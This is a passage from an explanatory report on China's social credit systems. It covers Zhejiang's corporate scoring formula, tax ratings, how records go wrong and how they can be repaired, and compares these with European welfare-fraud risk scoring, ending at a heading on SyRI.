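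Since January 2022, central bank rules have required companies that supply lenders with information for judging individual borrowers to hold a licence or work through a licensed bureau. A Sesame Credit score can still determine whether someone has to leave a deposit on a rented bicycle, but it no longer has the prospect of becoming a general measure of whether people in China can borrow money, which seemed likely in 2015.

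### Where private and public scores meet today

Although commercial scores have no official connection to the state's system, private and public scoring do meet in more limited ways.

Some private businesses accept city scores. According to Chen and Grossklags, residents with good scores can get discounts at tourist attractions, and some schemes let job seekers show employers that the city has verified their education and work history. A good rating can bring much larger benefits in villages. Under a scheme in Suining county, officials rated 565 people as trustworthy, which gave them access to a special credit line of 1.8 million yuan from the local rural bank, free health checks and cheaper haircuts. They rated another 38 as "untrustworthy", but it is unclear whether those people faced any consequences.

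In nearby Fengxian county, Ant worked directly with the local government. Their scheme lent 3.8 billion yuan to 210,000 people and companies, many of whom had never had a bank loan. The partners also used their data to offer trustworthy borrowers discounts on rent, parking and public transport. Because the lender and the local authority used the same data, the scheme came closer to merging commercial and municipal scoring than anything in Fuzhou or Xiamen.

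Private companies also receive large quantities of public records. Between 2015 and 2020, the credit information centre of Jiangsu province signed data-sharing agreements with 57 credit service companies, and 13 financial institutions requested 94 million items from it for lending decisions. The central guidelines of March 2025 call for combining public records with private credit information but do not create a joint score. A lender with access to both kinds of data can still build one for its own customers, and a person who is refused a loan may not know whether the reason was an unpaid bill or an old fine.

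## Scores and grades for companies

Chinese tax offices graded 54.67 million businesses in 2026, according to *Market entities' credit performance up* (Li, 2026). That is roughly ten times the number of people who signed up for Hangzhou's score for residents. Companies must take part, and one company can hold several grades at once. The tax authority grades it on its taxes and customs grades it on its trade, while another body may give it an overall grade for its whole public record. The law firm CMS (2026) says no single score covers everything yet, but it expects the authorities to develop one.

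### Zhejiang's formula

Zhejiang, a rich coastal province with a large private sector, was one of the few places to publish both its formula for an overall score and the results. In *China's Corporate Social Credit System*, Lin and Milhaupt (2023) counted 12 provinces and municipalities that had published scoring standards by June 2022. Only Zhejiang and Shandong had finished building the databases and software to apply them.

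Under Zhejiang's 2020 guidelines, a company can score up to 1,000 points in five categories.

| Category | Maximum | What changes the score | Average for 531 listed companies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic data | 80 | Executives' or the company's own listings | 79.5 |
| Finance and taxation | 195 | Unpaid debts, taxes and social insurance | 189.6 |
| Governance | 90 | Failed inspections, accidents, pollution | 88.6 |
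| Compliance | 450 | Fines, crimes, unpaid judgments, blacklists | 436.0 |
| Social responsibility | 185 | Awards, redlists, donations, volunteering | 70.8 |
| Total | 1,000 | | 864.4 |

A company starts with full points in the first four categories, and the province deducts points for bad records. The company starts with zero points for social responsibility and has to earn them.

In Zhejiang, a company cannot get the top grade just by obeying the law. A company that has never broken a rule or won an award keeps all 815 points in the first four categories and has none in the fifth. The province rates 800 to 849 as "good" and 850 or more as "excellent", so this company is rated "good" and needs 35 more points to be rated "excellent". It can get up to 60 points for being on redlists, 60 for honours and awards, 35 for donations and 30 for volunteering.

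A company with 60 points for redlisting, however, can lose 25 points for violations and still reach 850, which ranks it above a company with no violations and no honours.

Some failures can lead to deductions in more than one category. Suppose the builder from the earlier example runs a company that has ignored a judgment over a bank loan. The formula allows a deduction of up to 50 points for this under finance and up to another 50 under compliance. If the province made both deductions in full, a score of 815 would fall to 715, which is "fair" (700 to 749), one grade above "poor" (below 700).

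### How the listed companies scored

Lin and Milhaupt collected the 1 July 2021 scores of all 531 companies headquartered in Zhejiang whose shares traded on mainland China's stock exchanges. The scores ranged from 541 to 935, with an average of 864.39. Of these companies, 74.2 per cent were graded excellent and only 11 were graded fair or poor.

The average company lost about 21 points for violations and gained about 71 for social responsibility. Without that gain it would have scored 794, which is "average" on Zhejiang's scale. Almost all of the gain came from redlists and government honours, while charity added less than one point out of a possible 65.

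Lin and Milhaupt suggest that the scores may be high because Zhejiang's listed companies are unusually good or because the data are poor. Both explanations are plausible. Agencies were sharing their records badly at the time, and a fine that an agency never uploads doesn't lower a company's score.

### Political connections

Lin and Milhaupt then tested which kinds of company scored higher. They used regression, a statistical method that estimates how strongly each factor is associated with the score when the others stay the same. Their data on executives' careers ended in March 2018, which left 414 companies. They counted a company as politically connected if its chief executive or at least one director had held a government or Party post at division rank or above, division being the third of six main levels. Just over half of the companies met this definition.

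Connected companies scored 10.5 points more than similar companies without connections. This difference is modest, about a fifth of the standard deviation of the scores (a measure of their spread). A company with three times the assets of another scored higher by about the same amount. Profitability, state ownership and the share of independent directors on the board had no clear relationship with the total score.

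Companies with more debt scored lower. A rise of ten percentage points in the leverage ratio, which measures debt, went with a loss of about five points. Lin and Milhaupt wrongly write that a 1 per cent increase in the ratio lowers the score by 50.785 points. They entered leverage as a ratio with an average of 0.43, so that figure applies to a rise of a whole unit, from 0 to 1. On their reading, a rise of ten percentage points would lower the score by about 500 points, more than the gap between the best and worst scores in the sample.

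Lin and Milhaupt repeated the analysis for each category to find out where the connected companies gained their points. The advantage was statistically significant only in social responsibility, where it was 4.5 points. They concluded that connected companies receive "soft merits" from the authorities, and found no evidence that these companies obey the law better.

SCCEI's *China's Corporate Social Credit System and Its Implications*, a Stanford summary of the study, lists charitable donations first among those merits, but the scores don't support that emphasis. Even if connected companies had earned every charity point in the sample, they would have averaged only about 1.5 charity points each, so redlists and awards must account for most of the 4.5 points.

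A bigger problem with the explanation is that the evidence for it is weaker than the evidence that connected companies score higher. The 4.5 points are less than half of the total advantage, and they are statistically significant only at the 10 per cent level, which is looser than the usual 5 per cent. The estimate for compliance is slightly larger, at 4.7 points, but too uncertain to rule out zero. Connected companies might therefore also have cleaner records, either because they behave better or because officials hesitate to fine them.

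The study found little evidence that Zhejiang rewarded companies for declaring loyalty to the Party. A quarter of the companies had amended their charters to give the Party a formal role in their governance, and they scored no higher than the rest. Lin and Milhaupt worry more about how the formula could change. A local government can redefine social responsibility whenever Party priorities change, and managers might then pursue points at the expense of running the business well. They also see a possible benefit, since a province could use the same flexibility to reward companies for meeting serious environmental standards.

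Kristin van Zwieten, of Oxford University's law faculty, raised several doubts in a commentary on an earlier version of the study, including one about the sample. Zhejiang had scored about 3 million businesses by June 2021, and the study covered roughly one in 5,600 of them. All were listed companies, which have far more chances to win government awards than a corner shop does.

Van Zwieten also questioned whether Zhejiang's score was much more than a compliance rating, since basic data, finance and compliance make up 72.5 per cent of it. It may be unsurprising that companies with government connections do well in a category that counts government awards, and Van Zwieten asked who that result matters to.

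An extra ten points probably mattered little to most of these listed companies. Zhejiang stepped up supervision of companies rated fair or poor and those on national blacklists, so inspectors would not have treated a company with 865 points differently if it had ten more. The extra points could matter to a company just below 850 if a bank or an official asks for an excellent rating, and smaller companies without awards are more likely to be in that position.

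### The tax rating

Regulators also grade companies within their own fields. Customs has three levels, from certified companies at the top to "discredited" ones at the bottom. The tax rating has more detailed public rules than most. The State Taxation Administration's *Measures for the Administration of Tax and Fee Payment Credit* (2025), in force since July 2025, set out five grades.

| Grade | Points | Main consequences |
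|---|---|---|
| A | 90 or more | Public listing, easier access to invoices |
| B | 70 to under 90 | Guidance, possibly some of the A benefits |
| M | New companies, or 70 or more with no business income | Guidance |
| C | 40 to under 70 | Stricter supervision, possibly some of the D measures |
| D | Under 40, or a serious violation | Limits on invoices, close monitoring |

A company loses 5 points for each month in which it files a return late and 3 each time it submits its accounts late. If it owes tax at the end of the year, it loses 5 points for a debt below 50,000 yuan, 11 for a debt of up to 1 million yuan and 22 for a larger one. It loses 11 points for giving the tax office false information.

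A company's score starts at 100 if the tax office has a full set of data on it, including results from audits or other occasional checks. Without those results it starts at 93, or at 90 if the company's routine data are also incomplete.

The same mistake can lead to different grades. If two bakeries, both more than three years old, each file one return late, the one that tax officers have checked without finding a problem falls from 100 to 95 and gets an A. The other, which they have never checked, falls from 93 to 88 and gets a B, unless it corrects the mistake quickly enough to win back points. This is partly reasonable, because the tax office has better evidence about the first bakery, but a company usually cannot choose whether it is audited. An A also adds one point to the next year's starting score, up to the limit of 100, so an early advantage can last.

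Some companies cannot get an A however many points they have, including those less than three years old and those graded D the year before. Others go straight to D, for example for issuing fake invoices, or for evading at least 100,000 yuan in tax if that is at least 10% of what they owed.

A company with an A grade can collect up to three months' supply of value-added tax invoices at once. After three A grades in a row, the tax office may assign a member of staff to help with its tax affairs. The tax office limits the supply of invoices to companies with a D grade. This can badly hurt their sales, because business customers need the invoices to reclaim tax and may buy elsewhere if they can't get them.

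If the person responsible for a company rated D, the worst grade, later registers or runs another company, the tax office gives that company a D as well, even if it has not yet filed a return. This makes it harder to abandon a company with tax debts and start again under a new name, a practice that was one of the problems social credit was supposed to solve.

In 2026, 14.4 per cent of rated businesses got an A, according to Li. The tax authority classed 47.11 million businesses as creditworthy, which leaves about 7.6 million that it did not. Self-employed people can now volunteer for a rating, and 37,000 did. More than a third of them got an A, probably because those who expected a good grade had the most reason to apply.

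### The State Council's plan of March 2026

Sectoral ratings developed separately, and local governments added their own. The State Council's General Office wants to connect these ratings under its *Implementation Plan for Establishing a Comprehensive Evaluation System for Enterprise Credit Status*, dated 29 March 2026.

The plan separates public credit evaluation from market evaluation, in which credit agencies and trade associations estimate the risk that a company will break its commitments to lenders and business partners. For public evaluation, the NDRC gives each company an overall grade, and industry regulators can add grades for their own fields.

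The main rules for public evaluations are:

- The grades are in principle A, B, C and D. An agency that uses points must say which scores correspond to which grade.
- No more than a year may pass between two evaluations of the same company.
- Agencies must publish their rules.
- A company with a D overall cannot get an A from an industry regulator.
- Each industry regulator must use one set of rules for the whole country. Local authorities may not rate companies in an industry without such rules unless the regulator agrees.
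- Regulators must find and clear away unauthorised local ratings by the end of 2026.

The last two rules address a burden on companies that operate in several places, since each province, city and district could previously score them in its own way. The plan also forbids authorities from using ratings to keep outsiders out of a local market or to reduce public services a company is legally entitled to. The yearly minimum is less demanding than the national centre's quarterly evaluations.

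For the overall grade, agencies must send the national platform the data listed in a catalogue attached to the plan. A national standard, *Specifications for Comprehensive Evaluation of Public Credit* (2025), lists the indicators that evaluators should use and how far back they should look. An ordinary fine counts for one year, while the revocation of a licence or a forced closure counts for three. Being on the court's defaulter list counts until the company is removed. Evaluators also look at inspection results, broken contracts, patents, awards, confirmed complaints and the records of directors and managers.

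Unlike Zhejiang's 2020 formula, the standard includes a company's capital, number of staff and age. A small new company could therefore score lower than a large old one with the same legal record. These factors may help predict which companies will fail, but it is hard to call them measures of honesty.

Under the standard, a company gets an A if it has few or no minor negative records, and a B if it has no fairly serious ones. It gets a C if it has at least one fairly serious violation or many smaller ones, and a D if it is on a list of serious violators. A company with an overall D cannot get an A in any industry rating, so a single blacklisting limits all of its industry ratings.

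A construction company that is on such a list for withholding migrant workers' wages cannot get an A from the construction regulator, even if its safety record is excellent. This makes the grade less useful to an official who wants to know which building sites are dangerous, though one can argue that a company willing to cheat its workers may also cut corners on safety.

The two levels of rating can also affect each other. Industry regulators must include the overall grade in their own formulas, although they choose how much it counts. The overall evaluation also considers whether any regulator has given the company its highest or lowest grade. One set of tax violations that earns a company a tax D can therefore lower its overall grade, and then its grade in its own industry. Under the 2025 rules, however, tax offices record other agencies' general ratings of a company but do not deduct points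 for them. They may have to change this to comply with the plan.

The standard lists the indicators but not their weights, which evaluators set partly by testing a statistical model on sample data. It also does not define the outcome the model should predict, so it is unclear what would count as a wrong grade. Companies in Zhejiang could at least look up how many points they might lose for a fine. Agencies must now publish their rules, but they could interpret this as covering only the indicators, not the weights.

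Under the plan, ratings should in principle use public credit information, but agencies may also use anything else they have obtained in their work that reflects a company's credit. Information that the national catalogue excludes could therefore affect a grade.

Some authorities were already moving in the same direction. Lexis China's *Five Authorities Jointly Advance Deep Integration of the Credit System* (2026) describes a March document in which the transport ministry and four other bodies called for standard ratings and graded supervision in transport. In its 2026 work plan, issued on 2 April, Suzhou told city departments to follow national requirements when they rate companies. Both documents are instructions, and neither gives the number of local ratings that officials have removed.

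### Fewer or more inspections

Regulators use grades most directly to decide how often to inspect companies. In 2019 the State Council told regulators to supervise highly rated companies less, and to warn low-rated ones and watch them more closely. The 2026 plan directs industry regulators to base supervision on their own ratings, but does not set the number of inspections for each grade.

Using grades to plan inspections sends inspectors to the riskiest businesses only if the grade reflects the risk being inspected. A company's late tax returns are weak evidence about the hygiene of its kitchen, so it makes sense to plan food inspections using a food safety rating.

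Inspections also affect future grades. If two bakeries are equally careless, an inspector might find a violation at either one on one visit in five. Suppose the first has a good grade and gets one visit in five years, while the second has a bad grade and gets one every year. Over the five years, inspectors will find, on average, 0.2 violations at the first bakery and one at the second, so the second will look five times worse. Regulators can correct for this by inspecting some companies at random or by counting violations per visit. The tax rating partly corrects for it by giving a higher starting score to companies that officers have checked.

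### Contracts, loans and online sales

Grades affect public contracts less directly. CMS lists exclusion from bidding among the penalties for specific misconduct, so a company normally loses access to public contracts because an agency has penalised or blacklisted it, not because its score has dropped. But Lin and Milhaupt report that redlisting raises a company's score and improves its chances in public procurement. Under the plan, regulators should also consider their industry ratings when they award subsidies and honours. CMS adds that highly rated companies may get approvals faster and acquire land-use rights more easily.

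The State Council encourages private buyers to favour companies with good credit in tenders and other business, but buyers are free to decide how to use the ratings and are responsible for how they use them.

Grades may matter most to small companies when they apply for loans. Xinhua's *China to set up framework for corporate credit evaluation* (2026) presents easier financing for small businesses as one of the plan's benefits. The plan encourages banks to use public grades when deciding whether to lend and at what interest rate, and to ask highly rated companies for less collateral. A highly rated bakery that rents its premises and has little to pledge could get a loan it would otherwise be refused.

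A company can obey every rule and still be unable to repay a loan. In Zhejiang, more profitable companies did not have clearly higher scores. A bank can learn something about a company's honesty from its public grade, but it also needs information about the company's sales.

Other data can fill part of this gap. Under the 2026 indicators for scoring cities, a city earns points for uploading information that lenders can use, such as companies' medical insurance contributions, housing fund payments and water bills. For example, it gets a full point for water data if the number of usable records is at least 40 per cent of the number of companies in the city. A steady water bill suggests that a company is still operating. Cities should need companies' agreement to use their utility payments, but the points give officials a reason to press for it.

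The plan also encourages online platforms to send more customers to trustworthy sellers and to act together against untrustworthy ones. A shop that sells mainly online could lose most of its income if several platforms moved it down their search results. The national list of penalties would offer the shop little protection, because the list does not bind private companies.

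## How errors arise and how a record can be challenged or repaired

An official record in China can be wrong in four ways. An authority may attach it to the wrong person, get the facts wrong, keep it in force too long, or hold a version that contradicts another authority's database. A risk score is a prediction, so even if it works for most people and every record behind it is correct, it may be wrong about a particular person.

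Most of the detailed Chinese cases come from Procuratorate Daily, the newspaper of the state prosecutors, who also supervise the courts and can seek retrials in civil cases. The newspaper has an interest in printing cases that prosecutors solved. These cases therefore show how errors happen, but not how common they are or how often people get them corrected.

### The wrong person

In 2020 Xu lent a friend, Dai, just over 20,000 yuan, and Dai disappeared. Xu knew only Dai's name, approximate age and home region. According to Procuratorate Daily (2025), Xu searched online, found several people who matched, picked one and sued. The court froze the savings of an unrelated Dai in Chengdu. Xu then sued another wrong Dai, in Chongqing, who found out at a bank in September 2023.

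The Chongqing Dai's name, age and identity number all matched the court's file. An identity number helps officials tell apart two people with the same name, but it does not help if the creditor names the wrong person. Every database that relies on the number will then repeat the mistake. The newspaper does not mention a blacklisting in either case, but both had reached the stage at which courts can list debtors.

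In Ningbo a similar mistake led to a travel ban. Shi, who ran a company there, could not buy a plane ticket in August 2022. An investor had lost about 330,000 yuan through an app that sold stakes in cattle, and the contract carried the name of Shi's company. Nobody from the company came to court, so the investor won and the court restricted Shi's spending. Procuratorate Daily (2023) reports that prosecutors later found that the seal on the contract was not the company's registered one and that none of the money had reached Shi or the company.

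Sometimes the impostor is a relative. After a fatal crash in 2020, a lorry driver called Lu, who lacked the right licence, showed the police a younger brother's licence and then posed as that brother in court. The brother learned of this in 2023, when he received an enforcement notice for a debt of more than 300,000 yuan.

Some victims could have stopped the error earlier. Lu, Zhao and Wang (2023) describe Yan, a 72-year-old farmer on dialysis, who received court papers about a stranger's loan and ignored them, knowing the debt was not real. The court ruled in Yan's absence and froze the account Yan used for medical insurance payments.

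Criminals also register companies with stolen identity cards. Feng Liming, from the northern city of Shijiazhuang, lost a place in an affordable housing programme in 2018 and then discovered two companies in Feng's name, one of which owed 3 million yuan in tax. *Identity Crisis* (The World of Chinese, 2019) reports that Feng spent a year trying to prove the fraud without success.

Shanghai's market regulator (2021) explained in a reply to a city legislator why a stolen identity card can be used to register someone as a company shareholder. The law did not require shareholders to appear in person, and the registrar checked only whether the documents were complete and in the correct form. Since 2018, Shanghai has compared names and identity numbers with the national population database, but a stolen card can pass this check because its details are genuine.

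### Wrong facts

The journalist Liu Hu lost a defamation case and wired money to the court to pay for a published apology. Months later he could not buy a plane ticket, and an official said only then that the payment had not arrived, according to Human Rights Watch's *China's Chilling Social Credit Blacklist* (2017). The bank transfer seems to have failed, and the court had treated the missing payment as a refusal to obey.

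A furniture maker in Hai'an, in Jiangsu province, owed a builder about 17 million yuan. The court's enforcement notice and its order to declare assets never reached the company, so it declared nothing. In March 2023 the court put the company on the defaulter list and restricted the spending of its owner, You, who found out when trying to book a flight. Although the debt was real, the court was wrong to treat the company as dishonest for ignoring an order it had not received.

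Errors can also favour the debtor. In 2018 a court in Yichang, in central China, closed a case on the ground that a tenant had paid the landlord all the overdue rent. In fact the landlord had received nothing. The court had returned the tenant's only payment, and the two sides had agreed to settle up if the authorities demolished the house, which never happened. The landlord didn't get the case reopened until 2023.

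### Old records and databases that disagree

In March 2022 environmental officials in Dalad Banner, a county in Inner Mongolia, fined a company 100,000 yuan for storing coal dust in the open. They published the fine late, so it counted against the company until later than it should have. In April 2023 the company was still under credit restrictions, and the tax office refused it a tax break. After prosecutors intervened, the officials cleared the record and the company got tax relief worth more than 1.5 million yuan, according to Procuratorate Daily (2024).

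The prosecutors then compared penalties against local companies with what agencies had published about them. They examined more than 1,500 leads and found problems in 463. This suggests that the coal company's case was not isolated, but it is not an error rate for the whole county, because the prosecutors may have looked first at records that seemed suspicious. Another company had received only a warning, for supplying false statistics. Officials published the warning for a year, although the rules then in force said that warnings should not appear.

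A company can look better than it should when databases disagree. A "hospital" of traditional Chinese medicine in Beijing existed only on paper and sold unapproved medicines online. A court convicted the person behind it in September 2023, but the company register still listed it as active because courts and regulators did not routinely share information about convictions. The market regulator revoked its licence in January 2024. By June 2024, prosecutors who compared court data with the register had found more than 1,000 leads on similar companies in Beijing, and regulators had closed more than 200.

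In June 2025, the State Council tried to reduce the number of conflicting copies of credit records. Its *Implementation Plan for Further Improving the Credit Repair System* (2025) makes Credit China the central place for publishing public credit information and requires regulators, in principle, to stop publishing records from outside their own fields.

### When a prediction is wrong about the person

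Suppose an authority uses a computer test to look for people who cheat on their benefits. In this invented example, 10,000 of the 1,000,000 claimants, or 1 per cent, cheat. The test catches 90 per cent of the cheats and wrongly flags 5 per cent of everyone else.

The test flags 9,000 cheats and 49,500 honest claimants (5 per cent of 990,000). Of the 58,500 people flagged, only about 15 per cent cheated. The other 85 per cent are false positives, meaning people flagged although they did nothing wrong.

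The general formula is:

share of flagged people who cheated = (p × s) ÷ (p × s + (1 − p) × f)

Here p is the proportion of people who cheat, s is the proportion of cheats the test catches, and f is the proportion of honest people it wrongly flags. The same test does much worse when cheating is rarer:

| Claimants who cheat | Cheats flagged | Honest people flagged | Flagged people who cheated |
|---|---|---|---|
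| 5 per cent | 45,000 | 47,500 | 49 per cent |
| 1 per cent | 9,000 | 49,500 | 15 per cent |
| 0.1 per cent | 900 | 49,950 | 2 per cent |

In the 1 per cent case, the test is right about 95 per cent of all claimants, so an official could truthfully call it 95 per cent accurate. Catching every cheat would raise the share of flagged people who are guilty only to 17 per cent. Halving the rate of wrong flags instead, to 2.5 per cent, would raise it to 27 per cent.

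The test is still of some use, because a flagged person is about 15 times as likely to be a cheat as a claimant picked at random. That may justify a phone call or a request for a payslip, but it does not justify stopping someone's benefits.

A false positive is also hard to challenge by correcting a record, because a claimant's address, income and family details can all be accurate even when the prediction is wrong. A Chinese company that gets a low grade from a statistical model could have the same problem.

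### Objections

The *Measures for the Administration of Credit Repair*, in force since 1 April 2026, set out how to object to a record on Credit China. The applicant can object to a mistake in the published content, a publication period that breaks the rules, or a refusal of credit repair. The objection goes either to Credit China, which has one working day to forward it, or straight to the body that made the original finding. That body has seven working days from accepting the objection to check it. It can take longer in complicated cases if it tells the applicant beforehand, and the measures set no upper limit on the extension.

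The wording gives "credit repair applicants" the right to object, so it is unclear whether a company that only wants a mistake corrected must first apply for repair. Sensible officials would presumably not require this, since an innocent company has no misconduct to correct.

A larger weakness is that the body that made the mistake also checks it. This works well enough for a typing error, but less well if the inspector misjudged what happened at the bakery. It would have done nothing for Shi or the younger Lu, because their records accurately reported a court decision that was wrong and that only the courts could change.

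Companies can also object to a grade. The State Council's *Implementation Plan for Establishing a Comprehensive Evaluation System for Enterprise Credit Status* requires the department that gave the grade to handle objections "promptly", but sets no deadline in days. A company that disputes a private agency's rating or data can ask that agency to correct or reassess it, and the agency may not charge extra.

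### Credit repair since April 2026

Credit repair applies to accurate records. The NDRC's measures divide violations into three categories, and a violation's category determines how long its record stays public.

| Category | Examples | Shortest publication | Longest publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minor | Warnings, small fines, the list of abnormal operations | None | 3 months, and normally not published |
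| Ordinary | Larger fines, confiscation of illegal property | 3 months | 1 year |
| Serious | Very large fines, loss of a licence, forced closure, blacklisting | 1 year | 3 years |

A company can apply for repair once the minimum publication period is over, or, for a minor violation, as soon as it has met its obligations. The measures do not set amounts in yuan for small and large fines; each industry's regulator decides them. Other laws and regulations can set different publication periods.

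The period runs from the date of the decision, not the date of publication. If the bakery received a larger fine on 1 June 2026, it could apply for repair from 1 September, even if an official did not upload the fine until August. This should prevent a repeat of what happened to the coal company in Dalad. However, the new rules now let a regulator publish a warning for up to three months if it considers this really necessary.

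Applying is free, but the bakery must first have paid the fine and corrected the violation. It submits proof of this through Credit China, with a public promise that its documents are genuine. The website forwards the application to the authority that recorded the violation, which has three working days to accept it for review or reject it, and another seven to decide. The authority must give reasons for a refusal. Credit China should normally answer the bakery within ten working days of the application, though a complicated case can take ten more.

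According to CMS's *Corporate Reputation in China*, a company that submits false documents gets a new record, which stays on Credit China for three years. The company cannot have its original record repaired during that time.

CMS also writes that records are removed automatically after the maximum publication period. Under the measures, this does not apply to companies that still have not corrected the violation or met their obligations. The regulator's own rules govern their records. A ban or suspension with a fixed term stays public until the term ends.

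Companies undergoing a court-approved restructuring can get temporary relief. The authorities have ten working days to hide the companies' records and lift restrictions that would hinder the plan, and must restore the records if the plan fails. A national rule now supports Beijing's practice of hiding such records.

Many businesses use the procedure for repairing credit records. Beijing Youth Daily reported that 285,000 businesses completed it in Beijing alone in the first half of 2026. Individuals have less use for it because Credit China does not normally publish negative records about them, and the courts have their own rules for removing people from the defaulter list.

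### Copies held by private firms

After a repair, the authorities must update the company's grades, but other copies of the record may remain. Private credit agencies that take data from Credit China must keep their files consistent with it, and if the two differ, Credit China's version prevails. Under the 2026 plan for company grades, agencies must also recalculate their ratings after a repair.

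The measures give private agencies no deadline for updating. The national centre that runs Credit China checks on them and can summon an agency's managers, or suspend or end its access to data, if a late update harms a company. Losing that access would be serious for a business that sells credit reports, so the threat may be effective. But someone has to notice the old entry first, and the threat does not apply to a supplier or bank that saved a copy of the bakery's fine for its own use. The bakery may have to show such a partner the current entry on Credit China.

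### The central bank's relief for small overdue loans

The central bank handles ordinary loan records in its own system, separate from Credit China. A missed payment normally stays on a person's credit report for five years after they pay it off. In December 2025 the central bank announced a one-time exception. According to its notice to banks, the exception covered overdue sums of up to 10,000 yuan each from 2020 to 2025, if the borrower repaid them in full by 31 March 2026.

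Borrowers did not have to apply. Those who had repaid by the end of November 2025 saw the change from 1 January 2026, and the rest saw it by the end of the month after they paid. Anyone whose report still showed a qualifying debt could complain by telephone or at a central bank counter, and the Credit Reference Center had 30 days to deal with the complaint. More than a million people in the Beijing area had benefited by late April, according to GMT8 Press's *In the Beijing area* (2026).

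The Securities Times reports that the central bank changed the repayment status from overdue to normal and the overdue amount to zero, instead of only hiding the entry. A lender who reads the report now sees a borrower who paid on time. This helps people who fell behind during the pandemic and later paid, but it makes the report less accurate. The bank's deputy governor, Zou Lan, defended the limits on amount and date as a way to keep pressure on people with larger or unpaid debts.

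The deadline has passed, and fraudsters target people with other overdue records. Huanqiu's *4 Per Cent of the Debt to "Clear Overdue Records" and "Repair Credit"?* describes agents who offered to erase such records for 4 or 5 per cent of the debt, in one case with half the fee paid in advance. Liu Xinhai, writing for Caixin, blames part of the problem on muddled public advice. People who cannot tell a bank record from a court listing or a regulator's fine may go to the wrong office and end up paying an agent.

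A borrower whose bank record is wrong should first ask the bank that supplied it to correct it and, if that fails, object to the central bank. In an example from the central bank's teaching material, a borrower wants a record deleted because the bank never warned them about it. The bank may be liable for failing to warn the borrower, but the record stays if the payment was late.

### Reviews, lawsuits and retrials

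A company that disputes a regulator's fine can sue the regulator or ask for administrative review, in which another government body re-examines the decision. It normally has six months to sue and 60 days to ask for a review.

The fine usually stays on Credit China during the dispute unless the reviewing body or the court suspends it. If the company wins, the regulator must report the result promptly and the website must remove or correct the entry. Companies still have a reason not to contest a fine, because a bakery that accepts a larger one can have it removed from the website in about four months, which may be less time than it would take to win a judgment in court.

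People on the defaulter list must apply for a correction to the court that listed them. Under the Supreme People's Court's rules, they can do so if they should never have been listed, if the details are wrong or if the entry should already have been removed. For example, someone who has given adequate security for the debt should not be listed for refusing to pay. The court has 15 days to review a written request and three working days to correct a mistake it accepts. If it refuses, the debtor can apply to the next higher court within ten days. Guidance from 2019 extends this procedure to orders restricting high spending.

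None of this helps much when the underlying judgment is wrong. Shi, the younger Lu and Yan all needed the prosecutors' help. In Shi's case, the court accepted the evidence about the seal and the missing money, set aside its judgment and lifted the travel restrictions. In the younger Lu's case, the court held his older brother and the haulage company liable instead, after the older brother had gone to prison for insurance fraud. Xu withdrew both claims against the two Dais with the court's permission.

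Yan's correction took about six months from the discovery of the frozen account and Lu's about two years, compared with the seven working days allowed for an objection to an entry on Credit China. Both corrections also depended on investigators who could obtain bank records, police files and expert opinions, which an ordinary person would have trouble getting.

A person whose stolen identity was used to register a company must get that registration cancelled before the records attached to it can be corrected. Under Chongqing's rules of May 2025, the victim applies to the office that registered the company, so someone whose name appears on companies in three cities may have to deal with three offices. Officials in Nanjing did cancel one such registration in 2026. Somebody had registered the company in March 2017 with an identity card lost the month before, and the card's owner could prove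 the loss because the police had a record of issuing a replacement.

### No notice, no reasons or nobody to appeal to

People often learn that they are on a list when a ticket office turns them away. The rules require the court to deliver a written decision with reasons to the debtor, but the decision takes effect as soon as the court makes it, so the ban applies even if the letter goes to an old address. The furniture maker in Hai'an asked the court to lift the measures and got no answer. The measures ended only after prosecutors and judges had persuaded the two companies to settle.

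Government agencies have stricter duties on paper. The State Council's December 2020 guidelines require them to notify people before listing them as serious violators, explain the grounds and check any objection. Agencies must also state in the final decision how to get off the list and how to challenge the decision. A company listed without advance notice therefore has a good argument in a review or a lawsuit.

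Reasons for a grade are harder to get than reasons for a blacklisting. If the scoring weights are secret, a company with a C cannot work out which record kept it from getting a B. It can only object to the records it knows about, without knowing whether correcting them would raise its grade.

The choice of court can be another obstacle. Shi Guanbin studied Chinese rulings on the misuse of names and concluded that people cannot use a civil lawsuit to challenge an administrative or judicial act that infringes their right to their name. Feng could sue the impostor in a civil court, if anyone found them, but would have to challenge the company registrations through the registrar or an administrative lawsuit.

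## Risk scoring of citizens by authorities outside China

Several European welfare agencies have used computer models to choose which claimants to investigate. These models give people a risk score before anyone has shown that they did something wrong. The agencies rarely publish the scores, and most claimants never learn that they have one.

### How a welfare-fraud score works

Suppose a city pays benefits to 30,000 people and has enough staff to investigate 1,000 of them a year. It can pick them at random, follow up tips from the public or use a risk score.

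To build a score, the city labels people it has already investigated according to whether investigators found a problem. Software then looks for combinations of characteristics that are more common among those found to have one. The city applies the resulting model to everyone who currently receives benefits, ranks them by score and sends investigators to those at the top.

The calculation can be simple or complicated. France's family benefits agency uses logistic regression, which gives each fact about a household a weight, adds up the weights and converts the total into a probability. The Dutch city of Rotterdam used 500 decision trees, each of which sorted people by up to nine questions, such as whether they were women. Each tree corrected for the errors of the trees before it, and the model combined their results into a score between 0 and 1. An official can explain a French score by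 listing the weights, but nobody could briefly explain to a claimant in Rotterdam how 500 trees had produced their score.

Both methods depend on the labels. Suppose investigators find a problem in 60 out of 100 cases that began with a tip, but in 30 out of 100 cases that came from checking a whole group, such as young men in one district. If the city investigated most women because of tips and most men in group checks, the model will treat being a woman as a warning sign, even if women and men cheat equally often. *Methodology*, the investigative newsroom Lighthouse Reports' account of how it tested the Rotterdam model, describes this problem. The labels may also mix fraud with honest mistakes, as Rotterdam's did.

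### How a risk score differs from a blacklist

Risk scores and Chinese blacklist entries can both make a person's life harder, but they are based on different kinds of evidence.

| | Welfare risk score | Chinese blacklist entry |
|---|---|---|
| Basis | Resemblance to people caught in the past | A finding that this person broke a rule |
| Who can see it | Usually only officials | Usually anyone |
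| What follows | An investigation | Penalties, often from several agencies |
| How it ends | The investigator finds nothing, or the agency recalculates | Payment, expiry, credit repair or a successful challenge |

Social credit in China and risk scoring elsewhere both let one authority act on information that a person gave to another for a different purpose. Both also depend on whom officials chose to check, since a person nobody has checked has no record of violations and does not appear in the training data. People may find out that they have been listed or scored only when, for example, they are refused a ticket or an investigator visits.

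None of the welfare agencies publicly ranked citizens by their general behaviour, so calling European risk scores "social credit" is misleading. It also obscures one way in which a risk score can be worse than a blacklist, which is that people may be unable to improve it. A claimant who scores highly because they are young and have children cannot do much about either, whereas a blacklisted builder can pay the debt.

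Public credit evaluation of Chinese companies is more similar to risk scoring, because evaluators may also use a statistical model and regulators use the grade to decide which companies to inspect. A welfare agency can also use someone's past violations as one of the inputs to its risk score.

### SyRI and the Hague ruling

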